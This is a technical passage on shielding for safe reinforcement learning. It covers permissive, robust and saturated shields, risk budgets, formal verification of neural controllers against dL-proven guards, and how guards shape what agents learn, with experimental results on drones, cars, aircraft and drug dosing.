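For the drone, V is 0.1 on both of the first two legs, and Q is 0.19 for both shortcuts. The shield therefore allows both shortcuts if δ is at most 0.526 and neither if δ is higher, so it cannot limit the drone to one. The problem grows with the length of the flight. If 20 legs with shortcuts came before the last one, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow every shortcut, and a drone that took them all would crash with a probability of 89%. Each Q is calculated as if the drone took no further risks, but the shield does not prevent the drone from taking them.

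A δ-shield can also allow a single action to exceed the risk limit. If the minimum risk and the limit are both 20%, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 40%. If the minimum risk is zero, the shield allows only actions with no risk, so it becomes as strict as an ordinary shield.

A shield with memory solves the drone's problem because it can allow the second shortcut only if the drone did not take the first. Heck and colleagues therefore define a shield as a function of the whole history and the agent's current choice. Because a policy may choose at random, this choice is a probability distribution over actions, and the history records these distributions along with the actions taken.

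### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Memory is no longer enough when the risks lie on different branches. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room. Each room has one safe action and one fatal action, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. The robot may choose the fatal action in one of the rooms, since it enters that room only half the time. But if it would choose the fatal action in whichever room it enters, it is certain to die.

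Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that no shield can be safe and also leave every safe policy alone. Consider a robot that would choose the fatal action in both rooms. The shield has two options in the left room:

1. It blocks the fatal action. It then also blocks a robot that would have chosen the safe action in the right room, although that robot's policy is safe.
2. It allows the fatal action. To be safe, it must then block the fatal action in the right room. But this also blocks a robot that would have chosen the safe action in the left room, whose policy is safe too.

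Each run goes through only one of the rooms. When the robot is in the right room, the history contains no information about what it would have done in the left one, so the shield has to treat safe and unsafe policies alike. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adjusting the probabilities. With a limit of 0, the conflict disappears because each branch has to be free of risk regardless of what the agent does on the others.

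### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues build one shield that assumes the best case for these branches and another that assumes the worst.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added along the current run:

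p₀ · (Q(s₀, d₀) − V(s₀)) + p₁ · (Q(s₁, d₁) − V(s₁)) + …

Here dₖ is the agent's choice at step k, Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the average of Q over the actions in that choice, and pₖ is the probability that the run reaches this point. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most the limit minus V(s₀). Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

For the drone, the shield starts with an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. But in the example with two rooms, the allowance is 0.5 and the fatal action uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room, so the shield allows it in both and the robot dies.

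The pessimistic shield starts from the maximum risk instead. It assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere and adds up how much the agent's actual choices have reduced that risk. It allows risky choices only once these reductions bring the total down to the limit. The drone's maximum risk is 27.1%, so its choices have to reduce the risk by 7.1 percentage points. The safe route on the first leg reduces it by 8.1, after which the shield allows the second shortcut. The shield always blocks the first shortcut, although a drone that took only that one would stay within the limit. In the example with two rooms, it blocks both fatal actions.

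Each shield fully satisfies one of the two properties and satisfies a weaker form of the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it intervenes only once the agent's choices no longer fit any safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, and it blocks a choice only if the choices so far fit some unsafe policy.

### Saturated shields

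Some safe shields lie between these extremes and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call them saturated. In the two-room example, the designer can pick any number p between 0 and 1. The shield lets the robot choose the fatal action with probability up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right one. The total risk is at most 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5. Every value of p gives a different saturated shield, and none is more permissive than another.

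Saturated shields always exist, but the proof does not provide a way to compute one in general. Heck and colleagues approach them step by step, using a log of what the agent tends to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice that the agent made or wanted to make there.
3. Compute the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause if the shield also allowed this choice.
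4. If this probability is within the limit, allow the choice from now on. If not, leave the shield unchanged.

In the two-room example, the shield permits the fatal action that appears first in the log but not the other. The order of the log therefore determines how the shield divides the risk, and permitting a useless action early may prevent a valuable one later.

This "offline" construction requires a log. An "online" version starts without one and extends the shield after each episode with the choices the agent proposed. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on.

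Extending the shield in the middle of an episode isn't safe. Suppose the robot enters the left room and proposes the fatal action. Allowing it there keeps the total risk at 0.5, so the shield would accept it. If the coin had sent the robot to the right room instead, the shield would have accepted the fatal action there for the same reason. The robot would die in both cases, even though every version of the shield was safe.

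The limit applies to each episode separately, like the safety budgets of adaptive shields, so an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes under a 5% limit may cause about 50 accidents.

### How much freedom the new shields give

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated problems: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out, and a drone delivery task in a small and a large version. The results below are for agents that maximize reward without regard for safety, with a limit of 20%. Each entry gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. This variant of the δ-shield uses the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

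| Problem | No shield | Strict shield | δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the corridor, the strict shield blocked 98% of the agent's choices, although the agent stayed within the limit without any shield. The δ-shield did nothing on two of the problems, so the agent exceeded the limit. On the large drone task, the δ-shield kept the agent within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields did, but a designer could not have known this without testing.

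The other shields were less useful. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the strict one on every problem. The optimistic shield allowed 97% of the choices on the large drone task, and the drone crashed with probability 58.6%.

The main weakness of the constructed shields is that they allow risky choices only after histories they have already processed. An agent that acts at random rarely repeats a history. On the small drone task, the offline shield for such an agent allowed 72% of the agent's choices, the same as the strict shield. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81%. But for the reward-maximizing agent on the same task, this memoryless version allowed only 24%, compared with 66% for the offline shield.

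After 40,000 logged steps, the offline shield was usually close to its final permissiveness. The online shield was the slowest but still handled at least 700 choices per second. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of memory. All the agents had fixed policies, so the experiments do not show how well the online shield keeps up with an agent that is still learning.

### When the probabilities are unknown

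All the methods so far require exact transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each probability with an interval. The result is a robust MDP, a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the worst probabilities the intervals permit. A policy is safe if it stays within the limit against every such adversary.

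To calculate the intervals, the software runs a simulator many times for each state and action and records where each run leads. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard estimate of a probability from such counts. Each interval may miss the true value with a small probability τ. If the model has ψ possible transitions, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most ψτ.

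Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the designer wants to be 95% confident in all the intervals together. Then τ is 0.00005. If an action never led to a crash in 100 trials, its crash probability may still be as high as 10%. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the upper end of the interval falls to 0.1%.

Counting can never prove that a transition is impossible, however many trials there are. The designer therefore has to know which transitions can occur, or at least a lower limit on the probability of each one that can. If that limit is 1%, for example, the software can rule out further transitions once it has established that the observed ones account for more than 99% of the probability.

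The software has to try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so this sampling is suitable only for a simulator. The 95% confidence then applies to the simulator's probabilities, which may not match those of the real system. The designer can also use data from earlier operation if it covers the relevant states and actions.

### A budget that the agent divides

The robust shield keeps track of a violation budget y, the probability of harm that the agent may still cause. It starts at the limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also a budget v(s′) for every state s′ that may come next. The budget for a state must be at least the minimum risk there, calculated for the worst probabilities in the intervals. The shield allows the choice if

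max over P of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where P ranges over the transition probabilities that the intervals permit for a. The average budget at the next step is then at most y, even in the worst case. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, the shield averages the left side over them.

These rules guarantee that the probability of reaching a harmful state is no higher than the initial budget. Under the rules, the budget never rises on average. In a harmful state, the minimum risk is 1, so the budget must also be 1. If the probability of reaching such states were higher than the initial budget, the average budget would therefore have to rise above its initial value, which the rules exclude.

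The drone starts with a budget of 0.2. The first shortcut leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and to the second leg with probability 0.9. A crash requires a budget of 1, so the budget v for the second leg must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.2, which limits v to about 0.111. This is enough for the safe route, which requires 0.1, but not for the second shortcut, which requires 0.19. If the drone takes the safe route first, it keeps its full budget of 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

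### Two theorems that seem to conflict

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that its shield is safe and admits every safe policy. This result also covers ordinary MDPs, which are robust MDPs whose intervals have zero width. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues is about a different kind of shield, so both theorems are correct despite the apparent contradiction.

In the example with two rooms, the robust shield requires the robot to divide its budget before the coin toss. The budgets for the two rooms may average at most 0.5:

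| Policy | Budget needed in the left room | Budget needed in the right room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal action only in the left room | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fatal action only in the right room | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatal action in both rooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shield rejects the third division. When the robot then enters the right room, its budget shows whether it has given up the fatal action in the left one. Heck and colleagues' shields lack this information because they receive only the history and the current choice.

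The agent must therefore declare in advance how it divides its risk, but only one step ahead. The shield is safe even if this declaration is inaccurate or poorly chosen. If a robot assigns its whole risk budget to the left room and then enters the right-hand room, the shield blocks the fatal action there.

Here, a shield "admits" every safe policy if, for each one, there is some way of dividing the budget under which the shield never interferes. The proof constructs this division by giving each next state a budget equal to the policy's future risk from that state. An agent that doesn't know this risk may divide its budget badly, and the shield will then block choices that a safe policy would make. The two approaches thus differ mainly in who divides the risk. A saturated shield uses one division for all policies, set by the designer or the order of the log, whereas under a robust shield each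 policy can have its own.

The theorem covers only policies that are safe for the worst probabilities in the intervals, so the shield may block a policy that is safe for the true probabilities. The theorem also requires the minimum risks to be exact. If the computed values are up to 0.001 too high and the computed minimum risk at the start is 0.049 below the limit, it guarantees only that, for every safe policy, the shield admits one that behaves identically with a probability of at least 98%.

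### Results with estimated probabilities

In the experiments, the agents used a fixed rule to divide their budgets instead of learning how. The rule raised the budget of every possible next state above its minimum risk by the same amount, as far as the current budget permitted. In the example with two rooms, it would give each room a budget of 0.5. The robot could then choose the fatal action at most half the time in each room, so the shield would block a robot that always chose it in one room and never in the other. The theorem about admitting every safe policy therefore does not apply with this rule, but the safety theorem still does.

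*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on two versions each of three tasks: managing the buffer of a media stream, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing a game modeled on Pac-Man. The software took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and the overall confidence was 95%. For comparison, one shield used the exact probabilities and another treated the observed frequencies as exact.

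The robust shields met the required safety level in the tests. With few samples they were overcautious and the agents earned less reward, but with more samples the reward approached that of the shield with exact probabilities. The shield based on plain frequencies often allowed higher rewards, but it frequently failed to meet the required safety level with small and moderate numbers of samples. In a version of the Pac-Man game where the player sometimes slips, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet that level.

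The measured safety levels are only a rough check because each evaluation had just 15 episodes. An agent that caused harm in 10% of episodes would get through 15 without an accident about one time in five. For the 5% limit in the ordinary Pac-Man game, the proof is much stronger evidence than the test.

The proof is valid only if every interval is correct, and there is up to a 5% chance that at least one is wrong. In that case, the shield may be unsafe in every episode. Including this possibility, the guaranteed limit on the risk in a single episode of the Pac-Man game is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10%.

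Sampling can also take a lot of computation. The shield for the Pac-Man game leaves out the coins that the player collects, which reduces the model to 4,624 states. With 20,000 samples for each state and action, building the shield would still take at least 92 million simulated moves before training begins.

*ProSh* (2025) also gives the agent a risk budget, but instead of building a model, it estimates the future risk of each action with a neural network that learns from the agent's experience. The method's bound on expected harm during training depends on how accurate these estimates are. The network has little experience at the start of training, so the designer needs other evidence that its early estimates are good enough.

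## Checking a trained network against the nondeterministic controller

A shield has to keep running for as long as the policy may change. Once training ends, the policy is a fixed function, often a neural network, and the designer can check whether the shield is still needed. If the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant, the shield never intervenes and can be removed without changing the system's behavior.

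Teuber and colleagues base a proof method, VerSAILLE, on this observation. It starts from a controller verified in dL, its invariant, and the guard formula that ModelPlex derives from the controller. Before the network is used, a verifier checks this formula for all states in the invariant, whereas a shield evaluates it for one state at a time.

### From the controller's proof to a question about the network

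In the paper's running example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The distance between them is p, and v is the rate at which p changes, which is negative while the follower catches up. The follower controls a, the rate at which v changes, which is positive when it brakes. (The paper's formulas mix two sign conventions, and this one fits its guards.) The controller decides at least every T seconds and has three options:

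- It may always brake fully, with a = B.
- It may keep the relative speed, with a = 0, if 2B(p + vT) > v².
- It may choose any a between full acceleration and full braking if 2B(p + vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)² and at least one of v > 0, v + aT < 0 and v² < 2ap holds.

The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which means full braking can still prevent a collision. The long inequality in the third guard ensures this is still true after T seconds. The rest of that guard covers the case where the follower stops catching up before the T seconds are over, which the published train guard for choosing any acceleration omitted.

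The network receives p and v and returns a. Its specification requires a to satisfy at least one of the three guards for every p and v in the invariant. Verifiers search for counterexamples, so the query is whether the network violates all three guards for some state in the invariant.

Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the network can replace the controller without losing the safety guarantee. They write the network as a hybrid program that picks an arbitrary a and continues only if a equals the network's output. Within the invariant, the verified controller allows every action this program can take, so the usual induction also proves the network safe for unlimited time.

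Networks are usually trained on a limited range of values, so the designer may limit the proof to that range, here distances up to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The plant model then excludes every run that leaves this range, so the theorem does not cover a follower that falls more than 100 behind.

The paper sets T to 0.1 and both the maximum acceleration and B to 100, without units. If the units were meters and seconds, B would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Suppose p = 5 and v = −25. This state satisfies the invariant, since 2Bp is 1,000 and v² is 625. The guard for keeping the relative speed constant fails, because 500 is less than 625. The third guard requires a to be greater than 21.6, so a network that returned 15 here would fail the check.

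### Nonlinear guards and linear verifiers

The networks consist of ReLUs, units that compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units output zero, the network is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Fast verifiers exploit this, but most accept only linear conditions, and the guards contain v². General solvers for nonlinear arithmetic are no alternative. Teuber and colleagues tried six of them on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, and none produced an answer.

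Their own algorithm, Mosaic, runs in a tool called NCubeV and combines both kinds of solver:

1. It adds linear approximations of each nonlinear comparison. For speeds from 0 to 100 and B = 100, for example, p ≥ v²/(2B) certainly holds if p ≥ 50, or if v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5.
2. It divides the input space into tiles that do not overlap, each with its own linear conditions.
3. It runs a linear verifier on each tile. If the verifier finds a violation, the algorithm extends it to the surrounding region in which the network remains linear.
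4. It checks the exact nonlinear formula on that region and discards the region if the violation was only an effect of the approximation.

The last step is tractable because a single linear function replaces the network, so the formula needs only as many variables as the network has inputs. This step also makes the method complete, meaning that NCubeV reports a violation exactly when one exists. The tiles avoid repeated work. For one aircraft network, the conditions allow up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduces to 19,000 queries. In the worst case, each additional ReLU still doubles the running time.

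### Proofs and counterexamples

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cruise control, to existing networks for aircraft collision avoidance and to an airship that steers around obstacles in turbulent wind:

| Network | ReLUs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | 87 s | Unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs |
| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | 124 s | Safe outside a small region |
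| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 270 | 21 min | Safe |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 270 | 17 min | Safe |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | 270 each | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | Unsafe |
| Airship | not stated | 4.1 h | Unsafe |

A counterexample is a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action that the controller forbids. It does not always lead to a crash, since the system may never reach that state or the guard may be stricter than necessary. The designer can check by simulating the system from the counterexample. For the first cruise-control network, one such simulation ended in a crash after a wrong decision near p = 5 and v = −25.

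Because NCubeV lists all regions with violations, the designer can also use them for training. Teuber and colleagues started about 13% of new training runs inside these regions and repeated this once. The resulting network was safe except at distances below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. An emergency brake can cover these exceptions, so in this case the shield is needed only in that small region.

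The aircraft networks give the pilot advisories such as "do not climb", with a separate network for each previous advisory. For the specification, Teuber and colleagues reused an existing dL proof for ACAS X. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, the network then advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Two networks passed, but this does not make the whole system safe, because the system may use one of the six that failed for the next advisory. Those two also had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

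Testing can reveal little about whether a network is safe. The airship's network completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew the turbulence uniformly at random, so the dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to occur in the test.

### Verification over a bounded time

Most tools that verify a network together with its plant work forward in time. They start from a set of states, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach by the next decision, and repeat. Each set is somewhat too large, and the next computation starts from it, so the errors build up. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps.

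Teuber and colleagues tested four of these tools on 0.009% of the cruise-control states. Three could not prove anything. The fourth took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, the time between two decisions. NCubeV took 124 seconds to check safety over the full range of states for unlimited time.

The comparison leaves out the work of finding an invariant and proving the controller safe. Forward tools don't require this work, so they remain useful when nobody knows an invariant. If the designer has one, a forward tool could in principle prove safety for unlimited time by showing that no run leaves it. When Teuber and colleagues tried this, the tool accepted only linear conditions, so they had to omit states near the edge of the invariant. With some settings, the tool then "verified" the network known to crash, because the network's mistakes lay near that edge.

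Another option is to train a second network to represent the invariant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark that requires verifiers to check such learned certificates throughout a bounded state space.

### Networks verified since 2024

Newer work has not verified larger networks with this approach. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a harder driving problem, in which the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time. NCubeV refuted their first network in 3.6 hours. They reduced the second to two layers of 16 neurons and made emergency braking more common in its training.

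This second network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 regions with violations in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of these cases, even emergency braking did not prevent a crash, which contradicts the dL proof. This happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse.

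Two papers from 2026 prove a network with 192 ReLUs safe for unlimited time. It chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, use the guard

c + K · dose ≤ limit,

where c is the current concentration and K is the peak concentration that one unit of the drug causes. The guard is linear, so an ordinary network verifier can check it. In one published set of values, K is about 0.0415 and the limit is 30, so at a concentration of 20 the guard allows a dose of up to about 240. The proof requires that each dose has passed its peak before the next one. What remains of earlier doses then only falls, and the guard limits what the new dose adds.

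In the 2024 method, a person combines the dL proof and the verifier's result on paper. The main technical advance is Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues that translates a single specification into both a query for the network verifier and a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assistant still accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the result.

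The dosing proof also has limits. The theorem's total concentration counts only doses the controller has given, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The proof holds for any absorption and elimination rates, but the verifier has to check the network again for each patient's values. Because the proof covers only overdoses, a network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats an infection.

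All these networks are small because the verifier has to cover the entire invariant. Other tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but Teuber and colleagues point out that those tools check only tiny parts of the input space.

### What removing the shield gains and costs

A verified network needs no monitor to check its actions and no fallback action to replace them. Prebet and colleagues consider this especially useful where no obvious fallback exists. The designer also learns about failures before the system is in use, whereas a shield detects an unsafe choice only when the network makes it.

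The result holds only for the exact network the verifier checked, so any further training invalidates it, even if the weights change only slightly. The dL proof and the guards remain valid, so the designer only has to repeat the query, which takes about two minutes for cruise control but hours for most of the aircraft networks. An agent that keeps learning while in use still needs a shield. To make verification more likely to succeed, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) verifies during each training iteration instead of only at the end.

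A wrong plant model invalidates the proof for a verified network just as it does for a shield. In the running example, this happens as soon as the car in front brakes. A monitor that compares the plant model with observed motion could detect the error, which is a reason to keep it even after removing the guards.

The model may also be wrong about what the network's outputs do. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" output of the networks supplied with their driving problem only lowered a target speed by 5. A car moving at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 on "brake". The guards relied on braking always slowing the car, so they did not apply to these networks, and Prebet and colleagues had to train new ones.

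If verification fails, the designer can still put the shield back. Without a shield, Prebet and colleagues' first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but it never crashed with one.

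## How guards change what an agent learns and how fast

Whether a network can do without its shield depends partly on how the shield was used during training. An agent learns from a record of its actions, the states that followed and the rewards it received, and guards change this record. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, as in a pre-shield. Replacement substitutes a fallback action for a forbidden choice, as in a post-shield. Projection is a form of replacement used when actions are numerical, and it executes the allowed value nearest to the one the agent proposed.

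The effect also depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and favors the one with the highest estimate, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly to increase reward.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward | Change to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent's choice, which is also the executed action | As received | Leave out forbidden actions |
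| Replacement | The executed action in Q-learning, the chosen one in PPO | As received, or minus a penalty | Often none |
| Projection | The proposal or the corrected value | As received, often minus a penalty | None, or the derivative of the projection |

### Masking and the values of untried actions

With masking, the system always executes what the agent chose, so the record is never ambiguous. But the learning algorithm has to apply the mask in its updates as well as in its choices. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate toward a target by a fraction α, the learning rate:

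Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Under a mask, the maximum in the update target should range only over the actions allowed in s′. The agent never tries the forbidden actions, so it never corrects their initial values. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and all estimates start at 0. The true values are negative, so including a forbidden action, whose estimate is still 0, would make the targets too high.

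A masked policy-gradient method sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others, so the network's scores for forbidden actions no longer affect the gradient. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, masked versions of PPO and deep Q-learning already exist, but masking is hard to add to an algorithm that doesn't already support it.

### Crediting the right action

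A post-shield works with any learning algorithm because it overwrites the agent's choice. But each step then has both a chosen action and an executed one, and the designer must decide which to credit with the reward.

For example, the vehicle has a speed of 1 and two free cells left before the wall. The agent chooses "faster", which the guard forbids, so the shield executes "slower" and the vehicle stops where it is. The agent earns 1 for each cell it moves forward and −10 for a crash, which ends the run. It uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.5, and its value estimates for both actions in this state are 0.

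Stopping earns nothing now. From a standstill with two free cells, the vehicle can move one cell at once and another two steps later, which is worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the agent has already learned this, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.81 ≈ 1.63, and the update moves one of the estimates halfway there, to 0.81:

| | Estimate for "faster" | Estimate for "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 |
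| After crediting "slower" | 0 | 0.81 |
| After crediting "faster" | 0.81 | 0 |
| True value without a shield | −7 | 1.63 |

The true value of "faster" is −7 because the vehicle would move two cells, earn 2, and crash at the next step. An agent that credits "faster" learns to prefer this action. This does no harm while the shield is running, since the vehicle brakes either way. But the shield has to intervene every time the vehicle reaches this state, and without the shield the vehicle would crash.

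*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield executed. This suits Q-learning, which can learn about an action even if the agent didn't choose it. But the estimate for the blocked action, "faster", stays at its initial value of 0, so if "slower" had a negative value, the agent would keep proposing "faster". The designer can prevent this by also masking the agent's choice, or by adding a second update that penalizes the blocked action.

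*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) distinguishes between off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from another controller's actions, and on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's own choices. When a guard replaces the agent's action, off-policy methods may record either action, but on-policy methods must record the one the agent chose.

Suppose a policy chooses "faster" and "slower" with equal probability, the shield turns both into "slower", and the reward is always −1. The choice makes no difference, so the policy should not change. If the agent records its own choices, half of the updates make "faster" less likely and the other half make "slower" less likely, so they cancel out on average. If it records "slower" every time, every update makes "slower" less likely, and the agent learns to propose "faster", which the shield forbids. Most practical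 methods subtract the expected reward first, which removes the error in this simple case but not in general.

The designer also has to choose the fallback. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the allowed action with the highest estimated value. An action similar to the agent's own choice disturbs exploration less.

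When Brorholt and colleagues added a shield to a trained cruise-control policy, the rule for choosing a fallback action had little effect. Compared with picking a random allowed action, following the agent's preferences increased the cost by 1.1%, and minimizing later interventions increased it by 3.7%. Training under the shield from the start had a far larger effect.

### Projection and the missing slope

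If an agent chooses a numerical action that isn't allowed, the shield can execute the nearest allowed value instead. If the allowed values form a convex set, meaning one without dents or gaps, exactly one of them is nearest to the agent's choice.

In the earlier example of a train moving at 20 meters per second with 120 meters left, the guard allows accelerations from −2 to 0. If the agent proposes either 0.3 or 0.9, the shield executes 0. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for this effect, where many proposals lead to the same action, next state and reward.

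Aliasing is a problem for methods that learn by following a slope. Many of these methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate each action's value, and then shift the policy in the direction that increases it. Suppose gentle braking at −0.5 would be best, but the agent proposes 0.9. All proposals between 0 and 1 have the same value, so the critic's curve is flat there and the agent gets no signal to brake. If an action has several numbers, only the part of the slope that points straight out of the allowed set disappears.

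If the designer treats the projection as part of the environment, the agent records its proposed action and uses the ordinary update. If the designer treats it as part of the policy, the critic learns only about corrected actions, and the update multiplies the critic's slope by the derivative of the projection. For the train, this derivative is zero for every proposal above 0, so the update is zero here too.

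Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both versions, and that the two make identical updates if the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only state values. With deterministic policies, the updates differ. The derivative of the projection is always exactly zero in the blocked direction, but a learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the agent to escape.

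Their experiments fit this analysis. They compared the two versions on balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use, with seven training runs per setting. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, the two versions performed similarly on the pendulum, but treating the projection as part of the environment clearly worked better on the other three tasks, because several runs of the other version never converged.

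### Penalties for interventions

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield corrects an action. A common penalty is w · (u − u′)², where u is the proposed action, u′ is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the train's agent receives a penalty of 0.81 for proposing 0.9 and 0.64 for proposing 0.8. This difference provides the missing slope and leads the agent back to the allowed range, where the critic can guide it to −0.5.

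Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with such proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none. One of these comparisons used real quadrotors. In their own tests with A2C, an algorithm that learns stochastic policies, penalties improved results greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly on energy management.

On the navigation task, the penalties slightly reduced the return. The shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best action is often at the edge of the allowed range. A policy that adds random variation to an action at the edge proposes a forbidden value about half the time. The penalty for these proposals pushes the agent away from the edge and onto a longer path. In effect, the agent now optimizes for avoiding the shield as well as doing the task. An overcautious guard makes this worse, because the agent is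 also penalized for proposing harmless actions.

The weight w is also hard to choose. On the pendulum, large weights made TD3 significantly worse when the projection was part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights and plotted only the best one for each method and task, so a designer who picks a weight in advance should expect smaller gains.

When the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the lost gradient, because the projection's zero derivative still cancels the penalty's gradient. One alternative is to add the squared distance between the proposed and projected actions directly to the policy's loss, which moves proposals to the edge of the allowed range but no farther.

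Markgraf and colleagues propose training an extra critic to predict all future penalties, which can lead the agent into the interior. The extra critic worked better than the simpler method on the balancing and energy tasks, but worse on navigation, where the best actions are at the edge. With the better of the two remedies, this version matched or beat the environment version with penalties on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

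### When guards speed up learning

A shield can remove the need for an agent to learn what is dangerous. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It survives long enough to reach the goal in at most about 12% of its attempts, so it rarely sees the reward. If a shield prevents the mistakes, the agent can keep exploring until it finds the goal.

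*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests this in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds that extends the MiniGrid library. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other actors that patrol, wander or follow the agent. The software automatically translates each world into a model and computes the shield from it.

In one world, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava. It slips with probability 0.1, north or south depending on the tile's tilt. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. One shield allowed only actions with a risk of at most 0.01, and another used a threshold of 0.001. The risk is calculated as if the agent behaved as safely as possible after the action. The shielded agents learned with a masked version of PPO and the unshielded ones with ordinary PPO. The results are averages over five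 runs.

With either shield, the agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. A few falls are expected because the thresholds limit the risk of each action but not the total risk. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training.

The difference was larger in a world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

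*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar test with a delivery drone that must avoid a second, hostile drone. Here the unshielded agent did learn to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but the shielded agent reached that reward in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

These conditions favor a shield. In MiniGridSafe, the model matches the simulator by construction, and training time excludes the work of building a model for a real system. Both publications present their results as learning curves from five runs, which are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for an exact speedup.

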